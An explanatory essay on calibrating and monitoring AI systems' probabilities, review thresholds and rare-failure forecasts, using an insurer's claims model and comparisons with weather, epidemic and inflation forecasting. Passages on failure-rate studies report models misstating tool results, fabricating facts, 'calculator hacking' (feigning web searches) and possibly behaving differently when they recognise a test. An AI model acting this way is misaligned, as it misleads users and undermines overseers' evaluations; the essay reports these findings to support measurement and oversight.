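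Ranking claims by confidence is no longer enough if some errors cost more than others. Suppose a wrong decision would cost $1,000 on one of the confident claims and $100 on one of the others, and only one review is available. At the stated error rates of 2% and 30%, the expected losses are $20 and $30, so the second claim should get the review. At the true rates of 5% and 30%, the expected losses are $50 and $30, so the first claim should get it.

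### Reviewers' mistakes and limited time

Real reviewers miss some errors and introduce others. If they correct a share $r$ of wrong decisions and wrongly overturn a share $f$ of right ones, a review pays for itself when

$$p\,rL-(1-p)fL>C,\quad\text{that is, when } p>\frac{C/L+f}{r+f}$$

With $r=80\%$ and $f=0$, the threshold rises from 3.3% to 4.2%, and reviewing a confident claim saves 1 dollar instead of 2.50. If reviewers also overturn 1% of right decisions, the threshold rises to 5.3%, and reviewing a confident claim loses money.

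The catch rate probably also depends on the workload. Suppose the same staff catch 90% of errors when they review 200 claims a day, but only 60% when they review 1,000. Reviewing the 200 claims with the lowest confidence would catch 54 errors, and reviewing all 1,000 would catch 60, only six more for 800 extra reviews.

For deferral to reduce errors, staff must also do better than the model on the cases they receive. A claim that is hard for the model may be hard for staff too. If the model is right on 70% of such claims and staff are right on 65%, passing them to staff adds errors. The insurer should compare the two error rates for each type of claim before deciding which types to defer.

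Abstention can also help one group of customers far more than another. Suppose the model's confidence separates right from wrong decisions well on car claims but not at all on roof claims, and the insurer again reviews its 200 least confident claims:

| | Car claims | Roof claims |
|---|---|---|
| Decided by the model before abstention | 800, with 40 errors (5%) | 200, with 60 errors (30%) |
| Sent to staff | 150, with 30 errors | 50, with 15 errors |
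| Still decided by the model | 650, with 10 errors (1.5%) | 150, with 45 errors (30%) |

The overall risk drops from 10% to 6.9%, but customers whose roof claims the model still decides are as likely to get a wrong decision as before. A separate risk–coverage curve for each claim type would show this. The insurer could then send all roof claims to staff, though those customers might wait longer for an answer.

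### Numerical forecasts and fluent answers

Reviewers usually see the model's answer, and how they interpret it affects how many errors they catch. In February 2026, the Met Office announced the findings of a review of 25 years of work on how people use probabilities in weather forecasts. The review concluded that the public can interpret probabilities, which weather services have long doubted, and that people could find probabilistic forecasts more useful for their decisions. *Communicating Probability Forecasts* (Mylne, 2023), an earlier review by the same scientist, describes many of the experiments. In one, 153 students chose which of two temperature events to bet on. Those shown only a single expected temperature for each day picked the likelier event 68.5% of the time, compared with 85.2% for those also shown the range of uncertainty.

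*The Met Office Weather Game* (Stephens, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2019) reports a much larger test. In an online game, 8,220 people advised an ice-cream seller on when to work, using forecasts in randomly assigned formats. Players chose the driest shifts most reliably when the format gave the chance of rain as a percentage. Ratings of "low", "medium" or "high" worked less well, and on one question they were hardly better than a weather symbol alone. About 15% of players seem to have misread the question about probability and given the chance of the opposite event. The players were volunteers and had more education than internet users in general.

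People fare worse when they have to infer confidence from a written answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, recruited 301 people in the United States and showed each of them 40 questions with a model's answers. The participants estimated the chance that each answer was right without seeing the model's own probability. In the first experiment, 122 of them read the models' ordinary explanations. The table gives the AUROC for the models' token-based confidence and for the participants' estimates:

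| Model and questions | Model's confidence | People's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, short trivia answers | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The participants were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, and they generally overestimated the models' accuracy. The choice of questions probably exaggerates the overestimate. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions to cover all levels of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right, so people who expected ordinary questions would have guessed too high. The choice of questions matters less for the AUROC, which measures how well participants told right answers from wrong ones and ignores the average level of their estimates.

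In the second experiment, the other 179 participants read explanations that varied in length and in the model's stated certainty ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure"). Longer explanations raised participants' confidence but didn't help them recognise errors. The AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 when participants saw only the answer and the stated certainty. The stated certainty strongly affected participants' confidence, and "not sure" lowered it for all three models.

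These findings are consistent with the weather research, because the participants had different information. A forecast gives a number for a defined event, such as rain during one shift, and forecasters can check that number against what happens. The tone and length of a fluent explanation need not be related to the chance that the answer is right. This study used old models, so the gap may be larger or smaller for current ones.

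In the Weather Game, the software drew each outcome from the stated probability, so the forecasts were calibrated by design. The game shows that people can use a correct probability, but not whether they would notice an incorrect one, such as the insurer's 98%.

People also need to know what a percentage refers to. Stephens and colleagues cite surveys in which the share of people who could correctly explain a chance of rain ranged from about 19% in a US study to 79% in an Australian one. Some thought a 10% chance meant rain over 10% of the area. A label such as "98% confident" on a claim is similarly vague, since it could refer to the approval, the amount or every statement in the letter.

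### When showing the probability helps

Even people who understand a probability don't necessarily apply the cost–loss rule. Mylne describes an experiment in which students played a road manager and knew the cost of salting and the loss from ice. Students who saw the uncertainty in each day's temperature forecast earned more than those who knew only the average error. Also showing the probability of freezing didn't raise earnings further, and few participants came close to the best possible result, although the probability, the cost and the loss were all they needed. The insurer should therefore let software compare each claim's probability with the threshold, and leave staff to judge the claims it selects.

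Whether those staff should see the model's probability depends partly on what they know that the model doesn't. In Steyvers and colleagues' multiple-choice experiments, participants also answered the questions themselves and agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overrode it, they were right 33% of the time and the model 39%. To simulate a model that expressed its uncertainty accurately, the researchers then kept only the responses whose wording happened to match the model's confidence. Participants got better at estimating whether the model was right, but their own answers didn't improve because they had no better answer to give.

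People with useful knowledge can benefit greatly from a confidence figure with high resolution. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) presents a theoretical model in which a less accurate assistant can lead to better joint decisions if its confidence separates its right and wrong answers well enough. Suppose a person and an assistant are each right 55% of the time, their errors are independent, and the assistant's confidence always reveals whether it is right. The person would be right about 80% of the time if they followed the assistant when it was right and used their own answer otherwise. If the assistant were right 66% of the time but its confidence were uninformative, the person would not know when to disagree with it.

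But a wrong figure can do harm. In *Beyond Predictions* (2025), participants who saw an AI helper's confidence when it was too high were more likely to follow its wrong advice than those who saw only its decision, while participants who saw calibrated confidence were less likely to. Showing the insurer's reviewers "98%" could therefore make them miss more of the 40 errors in the confident group.

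Some evidence supports the opposite policy of overstating confidence. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) cites a 2022 study in which people made more accurate decisions when the AI appeared more confident than it should have been. Overstating confidence can help people who ignore good advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that an AI had been right about 76% of the time, but their own accuracy after seeing its answers was only 49.8%. Explanations raised their confidence but not their accuracy, which was 48.8%. The more confident people were beforehand, the less likely they were to adopt a conflicting recommendation. The reported test statistics imply that the study had only about 27 participants.

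*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* tests a more careful adjustment. It changes a calibrated probability before displaying it, using prospect theory, which describes how people distort probabilities when making choices. This improved people's decisions. But staff who later compared the displayed figures with outcomes would find them miscalibrated, and might stop trusting them. An insurer using this method would also have to keep the original probabilities for its cost–loss rule.

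Since these results depend so much on the people and the task, the insurer should test its own reviewers. It could add settled claims with known wrong decisions to the review queue, show the probability on a random half, and compare how many errors reviewers catch with and without it. With 200 such claims in each half, a rise in the catch rate from 70% to 80% would be about 2.3 standard errors. The test should also include correct decisions, because a display that makes reviewers more suspicious could make them overturn more of those.

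## Estimating rare failures

A model can be well calibrated on average and still make rare errors that do serious harm. Suppose one in 1,000 of the letters the insurer's model writes contains another customer's bank details, but the model's estimate is 1 in 10,000. The tenfold error adds less than a millionth to the Brier score and 0.0009 to the ECE. But if such a letter costs 20,000 dollars and checking a letter costs 5, the cost–loss threshold is 1 in 4,000, so the underestimate would lead the insurer to wrongly skip the check. At 1,000 letters a day, about one faulty letter would go out daily, and the audit of 50 would find one only about every 20 days.

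### The rule of three

A test that finds no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If each of $n$ independent trials fails with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance drops to 5%. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)\approx -p$, so

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

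Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the bound is about 1 in 1,000. The true rate may be much lower, but the test can't rule out a rate close to 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a service that handles a million requests a day would have about 1,000 failures a day. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the operator would need three million trials without a failure.

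The insurer's audits would take 60 days to supply 3,000 trials. At that rate, a bound of 1 in 100,000 would take more than 16 years. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the bound from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 630. The bound also assumes that reviewers notice every failure. If they notice only half, the bound for no observed failures doubles to 1 in 500. For a failure as specific as the wrong bank details, the insurer would do better to have software block any letter with an account number that isn't in the claimant's file.

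### Trials that are not independent

Suppose the 3,000 trials are 300 claims, each worded in ten ways. If all ten versions of a claim always pass or fail together, the test contains only 300 independent trials, and the bound rises to 1 in 100. If the versions' results are only partly dependent, the bound lies between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses 9,000 answers from each model to 90 prompts. If failure depended entirely on the prompt, 9,000 answers without a failure would bound the failure rate on new prompts at only about 1 in 30. The paper projects failures in use by multiplying each model's measured failure rate by the expected number of requests. How the models compare then depends on the definition of failure, for example whether it includes gibberish.

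Asking many different questions once each can miss failures that are rare on every question. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five open models. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, choosing the most likely token at each step. When they randomly sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them.

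An automated judge graded the answers, and its errors could inflate the second figure. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag about 63% of requests even if the model never failed. But the same judge flagged only 17.9% of requests for another model, Olmo 3, so false alarms probably explain only a small part of Llama's figure, unless the judge errs more often on Llama's answers.

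### Making failures more common in a test

Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, sample from the altered model, and then correct for the alteration. With $p(x)$ as the original model's probability of answer $x$, $q(x)$ as the altered model's, and $h(x)$ equal to 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $k$ answers is

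$$\hat p=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Suppose the altered model gives harmful answers 20% of the time and is 2,000 times as likely as the original to give each of those answers. The original's failure rate is then 20% divided by 2,000, or 1 in 10,000. In 500 attempts, the altered model would produce about 100 harmful answers, while the original would usually produce none.

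In their tests, the method matched estimates from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The comparison used 10,000 direct samples per request, too few to confirm estimates much below 1 in 10,000. The method also works only for operators who host their own model. An accurate estimate for one request may not apply to another, since Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude.

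### Projecting the worst case from a small test

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this variation between requests to predict failures in a much larger deployment. Their method has four steps:

1. For each test query, estimate the probability $p$ that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They call this the elicitation probability.
2. Convert it to a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$, and keep the ten highest scores.
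3. For each of those scores, find the share $S$ of test queries that score at least as high, and fit the line $\ln S=a\psi+b$.
4. Extend the line to $S=1/n$ to predict the highest score among $n$ queries, which is $-(\ln n+b)/a$, and convert that back to a probability.

In a simplified version with two points instead of ten, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries the worst query has a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 and the tenth worst has 1 in 10,000:

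| Number of queries | Highest failure probability expected |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 (from the test) |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 (from the test) |
| 10,000 | 1 in 180 (projected) |
| 100,000 | 1 in 49 (projected) |

Written as powers of ten, the probabilities have exponents of −4, −3, −2.25 and −1.69, so each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent by three-quarters. Sampling one answer per query in the test would probably have revealed no failures, but the method predicts that a deployment of 100,000 queries will include a query that fails about 2% of the time.

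Small errors in the highest failure probabilities measured in the test lead to large errors in the projections. If the worst test query had a failure probability of 1 in 2,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the last projection would drop from 1 in 49 to about 1 in 180. Fitting ten points reduces this sensitivity, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts still depend on which queries are in the test.

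The main experiments used 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances, with about 100,000 generated queries for each. Jones and colleagues fitted the line on 100 to 1,000 queries and predicted results for up to 90,000, or up to 500,000 when forecasting the chance of at least one failure. They compared their method with a log-normal fit, which assumes a bell curve for the scores of all test queries. The table converts their average errors, measured on a logarithmic scale, into factors:

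| Quantity forecast | Error of the tail method | Error of the log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest failure probability of any query | 47-fold | 235-fold |
| Share of queries above a chosen failure probability | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
| Chance of at least one failure | 19-fold | 330-fold |

For the highest failure probability, 72% of the tail method's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. If the average error covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The average error fell from about 105-fold with 100 test queries to 22-fold with 1,000. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit.

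These experiments mostly measured the probability of one sentence, which is quick to compute but leaves out other wordings of the same answer. A smaller experiment sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. The average error in the highest failure probability was only about 1.5-fold. But the probabilities were much larger in this experiment, which limits how large the error can be, and the largest extrapolation was from 100 queries to 10,000.

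All of these forecasts extrapolate by a factor of 1,000 or less. A service that tested 1,000 queries before deployment and then received a million requests a day would reach that limit on its first day. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work for billions of queries, but they have not tested it at that scale.

### Where the tail assumption can fail

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum tends towards one of three families. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, whose upper tail forms a straight line on their scale. They justify this by analogy with model training, where the logarithm of a model's loss falls steadily as the logarithm of computing power rises. Searching more queries for a high failure probability may resemble more training. The analogy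 makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove that the line continues beyond the test.

A separate kind of query could break the pattern. Suppose one claim in 50,000 comes from a customer who shares a name and birth date with another policyholder, and the model mixes up their files half the time. A test of 1,000 claims has only a 2% chance of including such a claim. The projection would be too low because the ten riskiest ordinary claims contain no information about this kind of failure. A filter that limits failures on every query could make the projection too high, because the probabilities would level off. Jones and colleagues suggest checking which family fits each dataset and adding margins of error, but their method does neither.

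### Predicting failure rates from real traffic

A developer with a model already in use can test its successor on real requests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI. They cut off ChatGPT conversations after a randomly chosen user message and generated the next reply with the candidate model. Another model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies was the forecast. After release, they graded the new model's replies to users in the same way.

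The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies. "Calculator hacking" means the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
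| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The median error across all 20 behaviours was about 1.5-fold, but all five errors larger than twofold were underestimates. Calculator hacking occurred at 21 times the forecast rate. A developer relying on that forecast would have expected the problem to almost disappear, but it tripled.

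The forecasts were no better overall than simply assuming that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. They were closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but their average log score was slightly worse. Among the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by at least 1.5-fold, the simulation gave the better forecast for 8. That comparison favours the simulation because it includes only behaviours for which the old rate was a poor forecast, and a developer can't identify those before release. The simulation was better at predicting the direction of such changes. Across three releases, it predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases for disallowed content, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused problems before.

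Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts before the release, then revised them afterwards without looking at the results. They also replayed GPT-5.4's conversations through the same model to find the source of the errors. The largest errors persisted, so they came mostly from differences between the simulation and the live service rather than from changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers say they have fixed the probable cause, but the published forecasts don't show whether the fix works.

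Williams and colleagues also searched about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. For one kind, the rule of three would put the upper bound on its rate at about 1 in 230,000. They assumed that their search would reliably detect a behaviour only after ten occurrences, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. This raises the bound to about 1 in 35,000, or 29 cases per million replies. The search would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, which is the evidence that it works, but that behaviour was fairly common and the researchers already knew about it.

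An insurer could replay its own settled claims through a new model in the same way. OpenAI's figures can't replace that test, because they exclude business and API traffic and conversations with attached files. Outsiders with no private data can use public conversations to estimate failure rates, though less accurately. The average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat, a public collection from 2023–2024, compared with 1.75-fold with recent ChatGPT traffic. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit of its experiments at failures that occur in about 1 in 200,000 messages and recommends targeted tests for anything rarer.

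### Weather beyond the historical record

Weather forecasters can check rare-event forecasts against decades of records. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq et al., 2026) compared four AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based IFS ensemble on heat, cold and wind over land in 2022. The AI systems were ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast. The paper defined a record as a value more extreme than any in the same place and calendar month from 1979 to 2021.

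Van Velthoven and colleagues scored every day, because scoring only the days when records fell would reward an ensemble that always forecast extremes. For heat, they ignored differences below the old record by replacing every lower forecast and observed temperature with the record itself before computing the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). If the record is 40 °C and the day reaches 38 °C, an ensemble member that forecast 35 °C adds no penalty, but one that forecast 42 °C counts as a false alarm.

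Two days ahead, all four AI ensembles beat the IFS on temperature, scoring 18% to 34% better for heat and 34% to 41% better for cold. Ten days ahead, the advantage shrank to 2% to 10% for heat and 9% to 17% for cold. For wind, three scored 16% to 19% better at two days, but GenCast-mini scored 29% worse. Only ArchesWeatherGen beat the IFS on wind at every forecast length and however far the threshold lay beyond the record.

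For heat, the AI ensembles' advantage grew as the threshold rose. At two standard deviations of the yearly maximum above the record, their two-day forecasts scored 55% to 62% better than the IFS's. Much of this advantage came from fewer false alarms. The IFS forecast such heat about eight times as often as it occurred, while the AI ensembles forecast it at 0.6 to 2.5 times the observed rate. But when such heat did occur, WeatherNext 2 scored about 18% worse than the IFS on the ordinary CRPS. There were only 28 such cases, and probably fewer independent events, because neighbouring places may have shared the same heatwave.

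*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* also finds that the IFS ensemble completely misses record heat much more often than the AI ensembles do. An ensemble can miss more records and still raise more false alarms if it forecasts extremes in the wrong places or on the wrong days.

The choice of reference data affects these comparisons. The main results used ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that all four AI systems had been trained on. When Van Velthoven and colleagues instead scored the forecasts against the starting fields of ECMWF's own forecasts, three of the AI systems generally did worse than the IFS on heat at the record, though most did better than it again on heat further above the record. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) compares single forecasts and reduces this problem by starting three AI models and ECMWF's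 physical model from the same fields and scoring all four against those fields.

The evidence therefore counts against the general claim that AI models can't forecast beyond past extremes, at least for temperature a few days ahead. It is weaker evidence about weather that is unprecedented anywhere, because a record in one place may resemble conditions elsewhere in the model's training data.

### What breaks the extrapolation

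Jones and colleagues assume that queries in use come from the same distribution as the test queries. Users who look for weaknesses violate that assumption. If one query in 100,000 has a 1 in 49 chance of causing a failure, ordinary users may rarely send it. Someone who discovers it would have a 64% chance of causing at least one failure by sending it 49 times. They could also share it with others. Similarly, claimants could copy a phrase that seems to get claims approved.

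A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, so its failure rate there can differ from its rate in use.

Longer tasks give a model more chances to fail, so a failure rate measured on single answers understates the risk of a task with many steps. New tools can add failures that earlier tests couldn't reveal. If the insurer lets its model issue payments as well as write letters, 3,000 letters without a failure don't bound the rate of wrong payments, and the insurer has to start a new count for payments.

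## Which forecasting methods carry over to AI systems

Projecting failure rates from a test works only while users, tools and tasks stay much the same. The other methods that AI operators borrow from forecasting also depend on conditions, which weather forecasting meets unusually well:

- Forecasters learn the outcome soon, and nobody disputes it.
- They forecast many comparable events, so they can tell a bad forecast from bad luck.
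- They define the event before it happens.
- The forecast doesn't change the outcome.
- The process behind the events is stable, or forecasters understand how it changes.
- The members of an ensemble differ in ways that represent known sources of error.

Not every method needs all six conditions. A Brier score is still a fair measure when the process changes, but recalibration and tail extrapolation assume that new cases resemble old ones. Only ensembles need members that represent known errors.

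### Rain and temperature

The US National Weather Service began issuing rain probabilities to the public nationwide in 1965. *Probability forecasting in meteorology* (1984) calls the field unique because it has very large sets of probability forecasts that researchers have evaluated in detail. An office that forecasts rain for every twelve-hour period gets about 730 outcomes a year from a single gauge. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, conclude that forecasters can give such probabilities "in a reliable manner", which in meteorology means the probabilities match observed frequencies.

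Experience with rain forecasts didn't guarantee calibration on every task. Murphy and Winkler (1973), in *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World*, asked four experienced forecasters in Denver about the next high and low temperatures. Two of them chose intervals that they thought had a 50% or 75% chance of containing the temperature. The other two stated the chance that it would fall within intervals of fixed width:

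| Interval | Average width | Stated chance | Share containing the temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the forecaster | 6.2 °F | 50% | 45% |
| Chosen by the forecaster | 11.7 °F | 75% | 73% |
| Fixed | 5 °F | 60% | 46% |
| Fixed | 9 °F | 80% | 66% |

Each row covers 120 to 130 forecasts, so the standard error is about 4 points. The forecasters who chose their own intervals were close to calibrated, while those who gave probabilities for fixed intervals were overconfident by 14 points. With only two people in each group, the difference could come from the forecasters as easily as from the format. The insurer could run a larger version of this test on its model by asking for a range of repair costs on some claims and, on others, for the probability that the cost falls within a fixed range.

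Defining the event also took some care. The official rain probability is the chance of measurable rain at a point, averaged over the forecast area, and the outcome is measured at one official gauge. *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts* (Winkler and Murphy, 1975) gives the threshold for measurable rain as 0.01 inch. Yet when Murphy and Winkler surveyed almost 700 of the service's forecasters, they found that the forecasters preferred different definitions and often used their own.

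In a second experiment, 14 forecasters in St. Louis stated the chance of rain at each of five gauges and the chance of rain anywhere in the area. Rain somewhere in the area is at least as likely as rain at any one gauge, and often more likely. In 89% of 770 cases, the forecasters' probability for the area equaled the highest of their five gauge probabilities, and in 8% it was lower. A language model that gives a single probability for a letter could make a similar mistake by giving the chance that one statement is true instead of the chance that all of them are.

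### Epidemics

Epidemic forecasts have clear targets, but the process being forecast is much less stable. From April 2020, the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a project of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts, collected weekly forecasts from many teams and combined them into an ensemble. In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) scored 28 models' forecasts of weekly deaths over 79 weeks. They used the weighted interval score, a proper score that penalises both wide intervals and outcomes outside them.

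The ensemble's error was 39% lower than that of a baseline that carried the latest week's deaths forward. Nine of the other models did no better than the baseline. The ensemble's 95% intervals contained the reported number 90% of the time. Coverage was lower for 25 of the 28 models, and was only 31% for one of them.

The two best single models came close to the ensemble, with errors 37% and 36% below the baseline's, but nobody knew in advance which models those would be. The ensemble made the best forecast less often than any other model, yet it ranked in the top half more than three-quarters of the time. An operator who can't tell which of several models will do best next month has the same reason to combine them.

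The forecasts were less reliable than these averages when hospitals most needed them. The models generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. During selected waves in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained the outcome less than 80% of the time. In Louisiana and Michigan, coverage reached 95%, but the intervals were very wide.

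Forecasts of COVID-19 cases did worse than forecasts of deaths. Deaths follow infections by several weeks, so recent case counts give some warning of them, while a forecast of cases has to anticipate new infections. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 9.7 million case forecasts. Only seven of 22 teams beat the baseline at state level. As cases grew in the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, the 95% intervals contained the reported number less than half the time. The CDC stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set it posted, the reported numbers fell outside the 95% intervals for most locations, even one week ahead.

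Epidemics break several of the conditions at once. People change their behaviour, governments change their policies and new variants spread. *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* (2026) describes forecast accuracy as degrading rapidly beyond a month, partly because contact between people can change quickly. A forecast may also lead people to stay at home. Cramer and colleagues note that health authorities sometimes revise the counts that forecasts are scored against.

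Later forecasts were better calibrated on average, but were still less reliable during sudden changes. In *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England* (2026), the 90% intervals for hospital admissions two weeks ahead often contained close to 90% of outcomes. Coverage for influenza dropped in mid-November, when admissions rose earlier than expected. Intervals can also be too wide. In *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026), the 50% intervals for COVID-19 cases 28 days ahead contained 61% of outcomes, and the 95% intervals contained 99.5%.

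For the insurer, a hailstorm or a new gutter clause is the equivalent of a new wave. A yearly calibration figure could look good even if the model's probabilities were badly wrong in the weeks after each one, so the insurer should score those weeks separately, choosing them by the date of the storm or new clause rather than by the number of errors.

### Inflation

Central banks publish probability forecasts as fan charts, which show future inflation as shaded bands that widen with time. Inflation has an official definition, and statisticians publish the outcome within weeks. But a bank that publishes a chart every quarter produces only 100 in 25 years, and charts made less than two years apart share many of the same economic shocks, so those 100 charts provide only about 12 separate tests of a two-year forecast.

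Suppose an evaluator rejects a 90% band if inflation leaves it in three or more of the 12 periods. A calibrated band would fail this test 11% of the time. A band that contains inflation only 75% of the time would pass it 39% of the time. An evaluation can therefore detect a very bad fan chart but can easily miss a moderately overconfident one.

The bank also acts on its own forecast. If the chart shows inflation above target, the bank will probably raise interest rates to bring it down, and the forecast may then look too high. Central banks often reduce this problem by stating which path of interest rates the forecast assumes. An evaluator using that assumption has to estimate the inflation that path would have produced, which nobody observes.

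### Four uses of AI

AI uses differ from one another as much as weather differs from inflation. The table compares claims decisions with medical imaging, open-ended chat and agents that work on one task for hours or days:

| Condition | Claims decisions | Medical imaging | Open-ended chat | Long-running agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, undisputed outcomes | Partly: audits at once, the rest after 30 days | Partly: often only for patients whom doctors investigate | Rarely | Partly: at the end, if a reliable test exists |
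| Many comparable cases | Yes | Many scans, but few with any one rare disease | Many requests, but of very different kinds | Usually not |
| Event defined in advance | Yes, by the policy | Usually | Only for narrow questions | For tasks with a clear test |
| Forecast doesn't change the outcome | Mostly, but some people don't appeal a refusal | No, if it leads to treatment | Often not, because users act on the answer | No, if it decides whether a run continues |
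| Stable or understood process | Between storms and rule changes | Partly: scanners and patients change | No | Rarely: tools and websites change |
| Ensemble represents known errors | Only for measured input errors | Only for measured image noise | No | No |

Claims decisions are the most similar to weather forecasting. The insurer gets more outcomes from one day's claims than a rain gauge provides in a year, though it waits 30 days for most of them. It also knows about some changes in advance because it writes the policy.

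In medical imaging, missing outcomes can make a model look better than it is. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients have cancer, and a model flags 50 patients, including 8 of the 10. If only flagged patients get a biopsy, the hospital's records show eight cancers, all found by the model. The other two appear only if those patients return with symptoms. A random check of 50 unflagged scans would have about a 10% chance of including at least one of them. Following every patient for a year or two would give a better estimate of the model's accuracy, but the model may have changed by then.

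An operator can't usefully score the probability that an open-ended answer is "good", because reviewers would disagree about the outcome. It can score the probabilities of narrower events, such as a reply citing a document that doesn't exist. OpenAI took this approach in its forecasts for GPT-5.4, which covered 20 specified kinds of misbehaviour. Users could still learn little from good results on those 20 about whether a particular piece of advice was sound.

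Long-running agents can have the same problem as fan charts, with too few outcomes to check the stated probabilities. Suppose the insurer's agent completes 50 fraud investigations a year and states a 90% chance of success for half of them and 80% for the rest. If these figures are exactly right, the expected difference in success rate between the two groups is 10 percentage points, with a standard error of 10 points. A year of work would therefore give only weak evidence of whether the agent succeeds more often when it is more confident. Coding agents are sometimes an exception, because automated tests can judge thousands of short tasks quickly.

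### Whether to run a language model like a forecasting service

A forecasting service defines its events, records its probabilities before the outcomes and keeps comparing its scores with a baseline. There is a good case for operators of AI systems to do the same. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want calibration scores in every benchmark report, and Dolin and colleagues want statistical monitoring to become standard in hospitals. Both changes would be steps in this direction.

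One objection is that a language model's reasoning is opaque. But so was the judgement of the forecasters in Denver. The researchers didn't need to know how each forecaster arrived at 75%, because they could compare the intervals with a thermometer. A score uses only the probability and the outcome, so it works equally well for a physical model, a person or a language model. (A provider can replace a language model overnight, though, and its track record then describes a system that no longer exists.)

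A more serious objection to using ensembles with language models is that sampling many answers varies only the choice of tokens. In a physical weather ensemble, the perturbations represent errors in the estimate of the current atmosphere.

Some meteorologists have similar doubts about AI weather models, which can produce thousands of forecasts in the time a physical model takes to produce one. For *Regimes of Scale in AI Meteorology*, Martin and Lin (2026) interviewed 18 people in US meteorology, eight of whom also work with AI methods. The head meteorologist of an AI weather start-up questioned the value of those thousands of runs: "What actual posterior distribution are you sampling from?" A posterior distribution gives the probability of each possible state, given the observations. If the runs don't represent that distribution, adding more only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong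 one.

Interviewees also described AI models failing in ways that physical models don't. One had seen stationary waves in humidity and pressure that had no clear physical cause and seemed to come from the structure of the network. Still, four interviewees, including the one who asked about the posterior, found AI ensembles promising. Martin and Lin chose people for their exposure to AI and didn't test any ensembles, so the study explains the concern but doesn't show how common or justified it is.

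Weather forecasters can test the concern directly, and at least one AI ensemble came close to the right spread ten days ahead. An ensemble can therefore give useful probabilities without physical equations. But such checks mostly look at one quantity in one place, and Howard and Barnes's AI ensemble did badly on the relationship between places. An interviewee gave the more extreme example of a forecast of 80 °F with two feet of snow. Flood and air quality models that use weather forecasts often assume that such combinations can't occur.

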